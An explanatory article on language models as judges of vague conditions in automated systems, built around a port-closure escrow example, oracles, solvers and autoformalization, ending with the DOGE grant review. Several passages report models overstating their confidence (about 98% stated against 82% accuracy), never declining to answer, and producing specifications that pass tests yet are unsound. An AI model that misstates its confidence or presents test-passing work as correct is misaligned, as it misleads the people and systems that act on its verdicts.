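# Language models as judges of vague conditions in automated systems: failures and safeguards

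## How a language model comes to decide whether a condition is met

Many computer programs act automatically when a condition is met. A bank's software, for example, charges a fee when a balance falls below zero. Until recently, the condition had to concern something the software could compute, such as a number, a date or a database entry. With large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, a developer can now write the condition in ordinary English, give a model some documents, and have the program act on the model's answer.

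Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, can settle those contracts by asking a model whether the event happened. Parties to a contract can tie a payment to a model's reading of an inspection report. US officials have used models to screen grants and contracts, and insurers can use them to screen claims. Online platforms have models apply content rules against things like "hate speech", and an Iowa school district used ChatGPT in 2023 to check its library catalogue for books depicting "sex acts" (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026, *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*). Office software can forward an email to a manager if a model classifies it as an urgent complaint.

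### One decision from start to finish

In an invented example, a buyer and a supplier use an escrow program, which holds money for both sides until an agreed event. The program will pay the supplier $50,000 if the port was "substantially closed because of severe weather" on 3, 4 or 5 March. Paying when the condition was not met (a false trigger) costs $50,000, and failing to pay when it was met (a missed trigger) costs $10,000. Having a person review the case costs $200.

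The quoted phrase, with its dates, is the condition. The evidence might be harbour notices, wind readings and news reports. A language model and its instructions form the interpreter, which reads the condition and the evidence and returns a verdict of "met", "not met" or "not enough evidence". Ordinary code then takes the action, which may be releasing the money, keeping it, or sending the file to a person.

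Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, built a system of this kind and ran it on 1,189 questions that Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market, had already settled. Each question came with written criteria. The software searched the web with a fixed query, kept up to ten sources, excluded anything published more than a day after the settlement date, and put the titles, dates and extracts into one file. Three models received the same file and instructions, and each returned YES or NO, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a written explanation. Individually, the models agreed with Kalshi's settlement on 81 to 82% of the questions. The best single model reached 92% on sports but only 62% on questions about companies, where criteria were often unclear and evidence thin.

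Kota chose events later than the models' training data, so the models had little information beyond the file. If the search missed the decisive announcement, a model could therefore read everything correctly and still give the wrong answer. The models also had to answer YES or NO even when the file didn't settle the question, which in the escrow would mean paying or refusing $50,000 on a guess.

### The oracle problem

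The escrow program might be a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that moves money automatically when its conditions are met. A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers share. Each computer re-runs the program and must get the same result, so the program cannot look up the weather on a web page, which might change between runs. It has to get this information from a separate service, called an oracle. This dependence is known as the oracle problem, because the program will run exactly as written on whatever the oracle reports, even if the report is false.

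Kota describes three existing ways to decide whether a condition is met. Chainlink combines reports from many independent operators, which suits asset prices, temperatures and match scores. Kalshi has its own staff check outcomes against sources that it names in advance. UMA accepts a proposed answer unless somebody disputes it in time, and disputes go to a vote. Chainlink's method needs structured data, while Kalshi and UMA rely on people for the hard cases. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the same limit in insurance, where the only fully automated contracts pay on simple pre-agreed events, as AXA's discontinued flight-delay product Fizzy did. A language model could extend these contracts to claims that depend on written narratives, police reports and repair-shop inspections.

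Much of the appeal is the low cost. Kota cites about half a cent per question for a model-based bot at UMA, with roughly 90% accuracy. But the model does not solve the oracle problem, because payment now depends on who gathered the evidence, who wrote the instructions and which model ran. A company that runs the same escrow on its own server depends on the same things, though it can usually reverse a mistaken payment more easily than a blockchain program could.

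### What changes when a model replaces a line of code

In programming, a predicate is code that returns true or false. The escrow could use one, such as `closure_hours >= 12`, instead of an interpreter.

| Property | Code predicate | Interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Same output for the same input | Yes | Usually; close cases can flip between runs |
| Inspectable logic | Anyone can read the comparison | Billions of learned numbers; any explanation is further output |
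| Defined behaviour on every input | The programmer can specify each case, including a blank | Some text comes out whatever goes in |
| Known boundary | 12 hours | Unknown until somebody tests for it |
| Sensitivity to wording | None, since the input is a number | A rephrased condition or document can change the verdict |

The predicate's advantages are real but narrow. It checks only whether a number is at least 12, not whether 12 hours was a sensible test or whether the clerk typed the right number. A port that shut for 11 hours on each of the three days would fail the test every time, but the parties could find that fault before any storm by reading the line.

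When a predicate receives a blank field, it stops with an error or follows a branch that the programmer wrote. A language model given a blank page still produces a fluent answer, unless its instructions and the surrounding code provide for the case. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six leading models financial questions to answer from a folder of documents. No model declined to answer, even when the relevant documents were mixed with irrelevant ones and the answer it gave was wrong. The test gave no credit for declining, so it is good evidence of what models do when nobody asks for a third answer beyond yes and no, but weak evidence of what they can do when a designer asks for one.

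### From a prompt to "yes" or "no"

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for what comes next. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) sets out the usual formula, the softmax function:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here z is a token's score, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called temperature. Suppose that after reading the port file the model gives "yes" a score of 2 and "no" a score of 1, and every other token has a negligible probability. At a temperature of 1, "yes" gets a probability of 73% and "no" gets 27%. If the software picks at random by these probabilities, about one run in four on the same file ends in "no". At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 88% and 12%. As the temperature approaches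 0, the probability of the higher-scoring token approaches 100%, which is why designers who want repeatable verdicts set it to 0.

That setting does not make the output fully repeatable. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and the order of the additions affects the rounding. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab that a server processes many customers' requests together, and the number in each batch varies with demand, which affects the result. An unrelated burst of traffic can therefore slightly change the scores for the port file. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured such changes in four small open models. Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed.

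For the escrow, a clear case should therefore come out the same way each time, but a near-tie may not. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark paper, likewise describes the variation left at temperature 0 as limited to items where two options are nearly tied. Its discussion adds, however, that when a model writes out long reasoning before it answers, one early word that differs can change the rest of the output, and that some of these models do not accept a temperature of 0.

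In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked leading models which of two parties should win in 500 questions drawn from real cases. Even at temperature 0, the models sometimes gave different answers to exactly the same question. Newer models have since replaced them, but hosted services still batch requests, which can change a model's answer. A builder who runs a model on private servers can remove this source of variation, which makes verdicts more repeatable but no more likely to be right. Doing so also slows the model down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%.

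### Why a stated confidence is not an error rate

Builders often ask the model for a confidence level as well as a verdict, and plan to act only when the confidence is above a threshold. Three quantities are easy to confuse. The token probability is the chance the model gives to "yes" as its next token. The stated confidence is a number the model writes, such as "95%". The error rate is the share of verdicts that are wrong, which can only be measured by checking verdicts against known answers.

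A language model generates a stated confidence number the same way it generates the rest of its text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right when they express it. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) measured stated confidence, token probability and accuracy on a hard test with ten options per question. Stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than accuracy and 25 to 60 points higher than token probability. The models tested were weak and got fewer than a third of the questions right, so gaps of the same size should not be assumed for leading models.

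Stronger models vary in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. In Sánchez's test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence on nearly all its answers and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to accurate about its confidence when it received only the relevant documents. The answers it put at 90% or more averaged 94.5% confidence and 94.8% accuracy. The test had 41 questions, each run three times. Its automatic grader sometimes marked correct answers wrong because of their format, so the true gap for GPT-5.6-sol may be smaller.

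ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and someone who guesses among four options and honestly states 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, level with a human volunteer at 0.105. Five of the 15 did worse than the honest guesser. A confidence that deserves trust from one model may be worthless from another, and the difficulty of the task matters as well. When Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, set ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to work on 100 open conjectures in geometry, its average stated chance of success was 62% and its success rate about 10%. It did tend to give higher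 chances to the conjectures it went on to solve, so the numbers carried some information about which cases were easier even while their level was far off.

A gap between reported confidence and actual accuracy can change whether the escrow program should pay. Suppose the interpreter returns "met" at 98% confidence. If 98% is right, paying carries an expected loss of $1,000 (a 2% chance of losing $50,000) and withholding carries one of $9,800 (a 98% chance of losing $10,000), so paying is the better automatic choice. If verdicts of this kind are right only 82% of the time, paying carries an expected loss of $9,000 and withholding $8,200, so withholding is better. A $200 review would cost far less than either.

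### Words that leave the answer open

Some disputed verdicts have little to do with the model. The words of the condition may not determine an answer.

A term is ambiguous when it has several distinct meanings and the reader must choose one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of "harmful", which can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. A term is vague when it has one meaning with no sharp boundary. "Tall", for example, refers to a single property, but there is no exact height at which a person becomes tall. In the port condition, "closed" is ambiguous because it could refer to ships in the channel or lorries at the gate. "Substantially" is vague because, even if the parties agree that they meant ships, that does not settle whether a port that turned away 70% of them was substantially closed.

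Scholars differ on how to separate vagueness from ambiguity. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats vagueness as a form of ambiguity in which the possible meanings lie very close together, such as "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm". The distinction is still useful to a builder, because stating the intended meaning resolves the ambiguity in "closed" but leaves "substantially" just as vague. The same entry reports that people disagree about whether an elevator is a vehicle, and that individuals contradict their own earlier answers. Human reviewers will also disagree about borderline ports, and it is unclear what an interpreter's "accuracy" would measure in those cases.

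A borderline case differs from a case with missing evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "absolute borderline case" for a question that no further inquiry could answer, and gives the example of whether cutting one head off a two-headed man decapitates him. If the harbour log is missing, the interpreter should return "not enough evidence", and someone can find the log. But a second log will not help if the first shows that 70% of ships were turned away, and somebody has to decide whether the parties' phrase covers that.

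Builders can decide what a condition means before a case arises or afterwards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) uses this timing to distinguish two kinds of legal command. A rule, such as "closed for 12 hours", gets its content before people act, while a standard, such as "substantially closed", gets it after. Precision is a separate matter, as *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) also notes, since a rule may be crude or finely detailed. Writing a good rule takes effort even if no case ever arises, whereas a standard takes effort each time one does. A language model can apply a standard with very little effort, which tempts builders to leave everything to standards. A supplier then learns what "substantially" meant only when the model gives its verdict.

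Even careful drafting cannot settle in advance every case that might arise. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this limit open texture in 1945. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, quote his examples of a cat that grows to a gigantic size and a metal that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new sort of radiation. Past use of "cat" and "gold" doesn't settle what to call these things. Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness because more accurate rules can remedy vagueness, but no definition can rule out every possible doubt. Shapiro and Roberts trace many such doubts to background assumptions that fail. For example, "mother" worked well until the woman who produced the egg and the woman who carried the child could be different people.

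Even a strict definition could leave a gap of this kind in the escrow. Suppose the parties define closure as an order by the harbour master suspending all ship movements for 12 hours. The port then hands traffic control to software, which stops assigning berths during the storm, and nobody signs an order. The parties had assumed that a person would close the port. They can amend the definition for next time, but the current $50,000 payment depends on a case it doesn't cover.

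Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, gives a plainer version from legal theory, a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is debatable whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart called the plain cases the core of settled meaning and the debatable ones the penumbra. He argued that logic cannot settle the penumbra, because logic only determines what follows once a thing has been classified. For those cases "someone must take the responsibility of deciding". A bad way to decide, according to Hart, is to list features of the standard car (it runs on land, carries a person and propels itself) and apply the list everywhere. An electric toy car is then a vehicle and a bicycle is not. A programmer who turns the port condition into code too hastily can make the same mistake.

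A language model will classify a borderline case without indicating that it is borderline. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use "ambiguity collapse" to describe a model settling on one of a term's several legitimate readings without the deliberation and chance of appeal that usually accompany such a choice. People and institutions also settle on one reading, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge, but generally through procedures that identify who decided and why. An escrow system that acts only on the model's answer of "met" has no such procedure unless its builders add one.

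Even the core may be less settled than Hart supposed. Schauer (2008), in *Vehicles in the Park*, recounts the reply of the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who asked about a working military truck that citizens want to put in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, yet Fuller thought one could not tell whether the rule covered it without asking what the rule was for. The same problem arises if a storm shuts the port completely on 4 March but the supplier had no ship due until the 20th. The condition is met as worded, but if the parties wanted to compensate the supplier for delay, there was no delay to compensate. Unless the parties have written down whether the wording or the purpose governs, the interpreter will make that choice for them when deciding whether the condition is met.

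## Separating what code can check from what needs judgment

In the escrow example, the interpreter receives the whole port condition and returns one verdict. Much of that work needs no language model. Any program can check whether a date is 3, 4 or 5 March, and an official gust reading is already a number. Giving these parts to a model adds variability with no benefit. A better design splits the condition into smaller statements and assigns each one to code, a model or a person.

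The builder can sort most of the parts by asking whether a record that both sides accept already gives the answer as a number, a date or a fixed category, and whether careful readers would agree on which values make the statement true. If the answer to both is yes, code can decide. If the answer is in prose, such as a port notice or a news report, a model may be able to extract it. If careful readers would still disagree after reading the full record, a person should decide, or the parties should settle the point before they sign.

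### What rules save and what they cost

Moving part of a condition into code turns that part into a rule, so the parties have to work out its content at the start. Under a standard, that work comes later. Kaplow points out that it falls to people trying to predict how the standard will apply to their plans, as well as to whoever applies it afterwards.

Suppose the buyer and supplier would spend $4,000 on professional time to agree on a numerical test, and the alternative is a $200 human review of each storm. The test pays for itself after 20 storms, so it suits an insurer with thousands of policies better than two firms with one shipment. At half a cent per question, the price Kota cites, a model could apply the standard to 800,000 cases for $4,000. But the bot with that price was right only about 90% of the time, and a wrong verdict in the escrow costs at least $10,000. Errors at that rate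 would cost at least $1,000 per case on average, so the model's accuracy matters far more than its price.

Kaplow also points out that people are more likely to follow a command when they can easily find out how it applies to them. A supplier who knows that 12 hours of closure counts can decide during the storm whether to reroute a ship, while one who knows only that the port must be "substantially closed" has to predict the verdict. But a rule can be overinclusive, catching cases its drafters would have left out, or underinclusive, missing cases they would have wanted in.

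Legal scholars have raised a related objection to smart contracts. Parties to ordinary contracts often choose loose terms such as "commercially reasonable" on purpose, because they cannot foresee every situation and expect trade custom to fill the gaps. They also choose not to enforce some breaches. For example, a buyer may overlook a late delivery to keep a good supplier. A conventional smart contract must have every term specified exactly before it runs, and it then enforces each one regardless of what the parties would now prefer.

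With a language model as judge, the parties can again write vague terms such as "substantially" and leave the details for later, but the payment still follows automatically from the model's verdict. If they want to be able to overlook a breach, they have to give somebody the power to stop or change the payment.

### The port clause as a formula

The parties can write their condition in logic as follows, where ⇔ means "exactly when", ∃ means "there is at least one" and ∧ means "and":

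Pay ⇔ ∃ d ∈ {3 March, 4 March, 5 March}: Closed(d) ∧ Severe(d) ∧ CausedByWeather(d)

Each named part is a predicate that is true or false for a given day d. The parties then choose a test for each predicate and decide who or what will apply it.

| Predicate | Test for day d | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Berths shut for at least 12 of the 24 hours | Code, from the port log |
| Severe | Official gusts of at least 50 knots | Code, from the weather station |
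| CausedByWeather | The weather was the reason the berths shut | A model, or a person if the evidence conflicts |

Writing the formula forces choices that the English left open. For example, all three predicates must hold on the same calendar day. Suppose the berths shut at 18:00 on 3 March and reopen at 10:00 on 4 March. The closure lasts 16 hours, but six fall on the first day and ten on the second, so Closed is false on both days and the supplier gets nothing. If the parties notice the problem in time, they could count hours over any 24-hour period instead.

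A second fault is harder to repair. On 4 March gusts reach 48 knots, and the harbour master closes the port all day because he judges them too dangerous for the cranes. The "closed" condition is true, and the weather is plainly the cause. But the "severe" condition is false, so the program withholds the $50,000, although both parties would have called this severe weather when they signed. This missed trigger costs $10,000.

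Lowering the threshold to 45 knots would fix this case, but a gust of 44 knots would raise the same problem. More days would also count as severe, so more payments would depend on cause, the hardest predicate to judge. It works better to use two thresholds, with code treating gusts of 50 knots or more as severe and gusts below 35 as not severe. Code can then send anything in between, along with the harbour master's order, to a model or a person. This gives the parties a fixed rule for clear cases and a standard for cases that a numerical cutoff handles poorly.

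CausedByWeather can't be coded, because instruments can measure the wind and record the closure but can't establish that one caused the other. Suppose the crane drivers go on strike at 06:00 and the storm arrives at noon. The log shows a closure and the weather station shows 55 knots, but no instrument records whether the berths would have stayed open without the storm. A programmer could substitute a test of timing, such as "the closure began within six hours of the first 50-knot gust", but a closure caused by a strike during the storm could also pass it. Somebody has to read and weigh the port's notices and the union's statement, and this is the part of the clause where a language model is useful.

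The formula still limits the harm that a mistaken model can do. The program has to query the model about the cause only on days when Closed and Severe already hold, so a wrong answer cannot release the money after a calm day or while the port was open. The formula does not protect against missed triggers, because each added condition is another way for a valid claim to be rejected. If each of the three tests wrongly fails 5% of valid claims, and the errors are independent, about 14% of valid claims go unpaid.

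### Using a model once or at every decision

A builder can use a model to draft the rule's formula from the parties' English, or to judge each case when the program runs. A drafting mistake affects every case under the rule, but the parties can read and correct the draft before any money is at stake. Nobody can inspect the verdicts in advance if the model judges each case, though a mistake then affects only that case.

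*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system for governing software agents, which are language models that act by calling tools such as a booking system. The system uses a model only to draft rules from a company's written policy, and ordinary code then checks every tool call against those rules within microseconds. In a simulated airline service desk, 66.3% of an unprotected agent's calls that changed something, such as a booking, broke the policy. With the rules in force, the share fell to 2.6%. In a retail version, it fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The protected airline agent made only about a third as many calls that changed something, but its task success did not fall.

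The 66.3% figure depends on how one reads an ambiguous policy clause that requires the customer's confirmation. Under a more permissive reading, which accepts confirmation for a batch of changes, the unprotected agent's rate was 36.8%.

Automatic checks found structural defects in 37% of the candidate rules the model drafted for the airline and 13% of those for the shop. From the clause "authenticate the user before any action", the model produced a rule that blocked every tool until the user had authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication. It also required confirmation for eight tools that only look things up, so a customer would have had to approve a flight status check. Simple comparisons between the rules and the list of tools caught such defects without a solver or another model. These checks were still needed with a more powerful drafting model, because six of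 its 91 candidate rules relied on an input that the tool does not take.

Some rules are well formed but wrong. Yu and colleagues looked for such rules by replaying recorded conversations and counting how often each rule would have blocked a call in a task that ended successfully. One rule in a domain they used for development would have blocked 95.9% of such calls. The escrow parties could test their formula in the same way, by running it on past port closures and reading about each day it rejects. If the port had ever closed at 48 knots, they would find the fault before signing.

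Sound rules also block some legitimate actions. On banking tasks with no attacker present, the agent completed 79.2% without the rules and 70.8% with them. One rule, which Kaplow would call overinclusive, allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or that already appeared in the transaction history. It blocked fraudulent transfers, but also payment of a genuine bill whose account number appeared only in the bill.

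Using a model at every decision avoids some of this rigidity but is slower and more expensive. Yu and colleagues rebuilt an earlier system, PolicyGuard, in which a model reads the whole conversation before each call that changes something. Over 250 simulated airline conversations, it made 347 extra model calls and increased the average running time by 74%. Builders can also mix the two approaches. *Sapien* (2026) describes a policy language in which most conditions are coded but some are "semantic predicates", tests in ordinary language that a model answers within a limited scope. The escrow formula has the same structure, with CausedByWeather as its semantic predicate.

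### Checking conclusions with a solver

Once a clause is written in logic, a program called a solver can work out what follows from it. A solver determines whether a set of logical and arithmetical statements can all be true together. To test whether a conclusion follows from some premises, it adds the negation of the conclusion to the premises and searches for values that make them all true. If none exist, the conclusion must hold whenever the premises do. If the solver finds some, they are a counterexample that anyone can check.

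Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that uses this method, mainly to test chatbot answers against a company's policy. An, Bayless and colleagues describe its two stages in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. Before the service goes live, a model translates the policy into variables and rules, which people can inspect, test and correct. Then, for each answer, three models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. A solver compares the translations, and by default the service gives a logical verdict only if all three support the same claim.

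In the escrow case, suppose the port was fully open on 3 and 5 March, and somebody claims that the supplier must be paid. The service's categories would apply as follows.

| Facts given for 4 March | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shut 14 hours, gusts of 52 knots, weather the cause | Valid | The claim follows from the formula and the facts |
| Shut 14 hours, gusts of 48 knots | Invalid | The formula and the facts rule the claim out |
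| Shut 14 hours, gusts of 52 knots, cause not stated | Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false |
| Shut 30 hours in one day | Impossible | The facts contradict a rule that a day has 24 hours |

Here, "satisfiable" serves as the "not enough evidence" result. As an explanation, the solver supplies one scenario in which the claim is true and another in which it is false. In the escrow case, the scenarios would give different causes for the closure, which shows the builder what evidence to look for.

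Solvers are especially useful when several rules interact. An and colleagues give the example of a park with a senior discount, a low-season price, a tax and discounted credits that visitors can spend on admission. A chatbot told a senior with $35.40 that this was not enough for a low-season visit. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted this answer when asked to check it. The solver found that buying $15 of credits for $9 lowers the total to $35.34, even though using credits reduces the discount. Those models are now old, but a customer can verify the solver's counterexample with a calculator, whichever model did the translation.

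AWS advertised the service's reliability in the title of its announcement, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). An and colleagues report 99.4% "soundness", which they define as one minus the share of all decisions that were wrong approvals (10 of 1,689). This figure needs careful reading, because a system that never approved anything would score 100%.

The service's precision and recall on the same test matter more to the escrow. It approved 179 answers, of which 169 were right, so its precision (the share of approvals that are correct) was 94.4%. The test had 1,131 correct answers, so the service's recall (the share of correct answers that it approved) was 14.9%. If escrow cases resembled the test cases, paying on a "Valid" result would lose about $2,800 on average, and withholding payment would lose about $9,440. Paying would be the better automatic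 choice, but a $200 review would still cost much less than either.

Translating the policies into logic raised precision modestly. Three models that judged the answers directly, and approved them only when all three agreed, reached 92.4% precision and 32.4% recall. An and colleagues defend the lower recall by arguing that a wrong approval does more harm in a regulated industry than an unnecessary referral. They also ran this test without having people correct the translated policies. In a separate trial with Ryanair's refund policy, several person-hours of correction raised recall from 25% to 45.5% and eliminated both wrong approvals, though the trial had only 62 test items.

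The people who corrected that policy found a question no solver could answer. The policy offers a possible refund for a delay of at least five hours, but it is unclear whether a passenger who took the delayed flight qualifies. Someone with authority over the policy has to decide, just as the escrow parties have to decide what "closed" means.

### How often models translate badly

A solver works only on the formula it receives, so the reliability of the whole system depends on how accurately the model translates the problem into that formula. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) points out that if a model leaves out a premise or reverses an implication, the solver may return a valid result for the wrong problem.

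Models now translate clear sentences well. The system in *NeuroSTAR* (2026) turns English into temporal logic, which expresses the order of events, and reached 96.4% and 100% accuracy on its two strictest test sets. Its developers had first removed 48% of the benchmark data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies, and many contract clauses resemble the sentences they removed. When they turned to driving law, the main obstacle was the lack of a vocabulary of basic predicates. The escrow formula has the same limitation. If the port reopened for tankers only, the predicate Closed could not express this, and somebody would have to add a new one.

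Disagreement between translations of a sentence into formal logic can reveal that the sentence is difficult. Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026), in *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, sampled ten translations of each sentence and used a solver to group those with the same logical meaning. The largest group was likely to be right when it dominated, but unreliable when the translations scattered. The small models they tested matched the reference formula on the first attempt only 4 to 43% of the time, and their best specially trained model did so 44% of the time. Those rates are weak evidence about leading models, but with any model, a builder can treat scattered translations as a reason to ask the parties to clarify the sentence.

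In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) look for two formulas instead of a single correct one: a sufficient formula, which implies the original statement, and a necessary formula, which the statement implies. The escrow could safely pay when the sufficient formula is true and safely refuse when the necessary one is false. Acar and Goldweber use the term "ambiguity residue" for the situations that the candidate formulas leave undecided. The 48-knot closure might be one of these, and a person could then decide it.

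To find a sufficient formula, their method has a model draft several candidates and a solver order them from strict to loose. The search starts with a strict candidate and moves towards looser ones, and at each step a model answers a narrow question about the added cases. If the search moved from "at least 50 knots" to "at least 45 knots", the question would be whether closures in gusts of 45 to 49 knots also count. A wrong "no" leaves the formula stricter than it needs to be, which is safe for the buyer's money, but a wrong "yes" can make it unsafe. Acar and Goldweber give a computer-checked proof that the result is safe as long as every "yes" is correct.

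Acar and Goldweber tested the method on security requirements for AWS. Experts judged 20 cases and found that the method never selected an unsafe formula, while choosing the most common translation gave an unsafe one in 25% of cases. When the same model judged each formula as a whole instead of in narrow steps, it also selected an unsafe formula in 25% of cases, and it rejected every candidate in another 30%. With no failures in only 20 cases, the method's true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%. In a further 152 statements, Acar and Goldweber confirmed three unsafe selections, but there may have been more, because they inspected only the selections that another model had flagged.

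In a larger test of model-written specifications, *Beyond Postconditions* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2025) gave models short descriptions of 164 Python programming problems and asked for a contract for each, meaning conditions on a function's inputs and outputs. The paper calls a contract sound if it accepts only valid inputs and a correct program always satisfies it. GPT-5 wrote a sound contract on the first attempt 81.1% of the time, GPT-4o 72.8% and the open model CodeQwen 2.5 66.7%. The checking tool counted a contract as sound if it found no violation within 60 seconds, so the true rates may be somewhat lower.

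The same experiment shows that answers can pass tests without being sound. When Richter and Wehrheim used an older prompt that asked only for conditions on the output, 86.6% of GPT-5's answers passed the available tests, but only 13.0% were sound. Most of the unsound answers left out assumptions about the input. For example, one specification for a function that finds a number's largest prime factor didn't exclude the number 1. Sound contracts also missed errors. Only 29.9% of GPT-5's and 12.9% of CodeQwen's let the checker catch every faulty version of the program.

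These are programming problems with known correct solutions, so the percentages cannot be applied to legal or commercial clauses such as "substantially closed because of severe weather", which have no reference program. But formulas drafted for such clauses can fail in the same ways. An escrow formula could give the expected result for every past storm the parties tried and still leave out an assumption, such as that the port was operating normally before the storm.

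There are fewer tests on actual contracts, and they used older models. Wijayakoon, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Legal Compliance Evaluation of Smart Contracts Generated by Large Language Models*, had four models from 2024 write smart contracts from five legal contracts. They listed the sequences of events that each legal contract allows and measured how many the code reproduced. For a simple shipping contract with three sequences, every model reproduced all of them. For an energy-trading contract with 24 sequences, the best model reproduced 4% of them and the others none. For the terms of service of a digital currency, three of the four models left out the issuer's power to pause the system. Current models would probably do better, but the parties may not notice that a power is missing until they need it.

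Models can also check code written by others. Bartoletti, Lipparini and Pompianu (2025), in *LLMs as verification oracles for Solidity*, asked GPT-5 whether smart contracts had particular properties, such as that a certain user can always withdraw a deposit. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 92% over 667 tasks. The researchers had worded the properties as precisely as they could, so the result shows that the model could reason about code but doesn't show that it could interpret a vague clause. GPT-5 was allowed to answer "unknown" but rarely did. The paper also cites evidence that two leading formal verification tools for smart contracts sometimes report a property as proved when it is false, because the tools simplify how the blockchain behaves. A builder who has both a model and a formal verification tool should compare their answers.

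### What a proof covers

A solver is good at finding contradictions in a document before anyone relies on it. In the Ryanair trial, one translated rule denied refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, and another granted refunds to passengers the airline had refused to board. Both rules apply to a passenger refused boarding on a flight that operated. The service reported this case as "Impossible" and identified the two rules. The escrow parties could use a solver to check whether any combination of weather and closure leads to payment, or whether a later clause cancels the first.

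The solver's proof that the supplier must be paid shows only that Pay follows from the formula and from the values of Closed, Severe and CausedByWeather. It doesn't establish that "12 of 24 hours" matches what the parties meant by "substantially", or that the storm shut the port. If a model wrongly attributes the closure to the storm when the strike caused it, the solver can produce a valid proof and the program will still make a $50,000 false trigger.

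A proof also doesn't cover anything the formula has no variable for. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim permission to submit homework late. The service might report the claim as valid if the policy has no variable for whether the note is genuine. In the escrow, a forged port log showing 14 hours of closure would satisfy Closed just as a real one would.

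Repeated revision doesn't guarantee that the translation is correct, either. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced a feature that keeps changing a policy's logic until it passes the customer's tests. This can fix mistakes, but passing those tests is then no longer independent evidence that the logic is right. The parties need to keep some past closures out of the revision process and test the finished formula on them.

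*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes a stricter standard for translations: the written policy and its formal version must produce the same decision in every possible case. It also says that existing systems typically leave the translation to a model call that nobody validates. Even perfect validation could not show that a formula fully matches a vague clause, because in a borderline case, such as the port that turned away 70% of its ships, the English doesn't determine which decision is correct.

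## Defining the words before the model does

The formula for the port clause still contains words that the parties have to define, such as "closed" and "because of". If they don't, the interpreter will apply its own meanings, and the parties may never find out what those were. This happened in two US government reviews in 2025. In both, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that President Trump had just created, asked a language model to sort grants or contracts by phrases they had not precisely defined.

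### Grants that "relate at all to DEI"

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds books, archives, research and museum projects. In January 2025, an executive order told federal agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff rated each award from the previous four years high, medium or low for DEI and related subjects, or "N/A" if none applied. Justin Fox, a DOGE employee who had not previously worked in government or assessed a humanities project, then looked for more grants to cancel among those marked "N/A".

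According to Judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Fox gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with "Yes." or "No.", include a brief explanation, and fit into 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and he admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. In *Plaintiffs' Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), the American Council of Learned Societies and the other groups and scholars who sued state that he checked 1,162 "N/A" grants this way.

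Some of ChatGPT's answers are hard to connect with any usual meaning of DEI. A history of how plastics companies pressed cities to change their building codes got a "Yes", with an explanation that restated the lobbying and added the tag "#DEI". A project to recover damaged ancient texts attributed to Moses got a "Yes" on the grounds that it would give insight into Jewish thought. A study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs also got a "Yes", as did a plan to digitise old anatomy books with paper flaps, where the explanation cited "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts". Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT. When lawyers showed him the flap-book explanation, he said it mischaracterised the grant.

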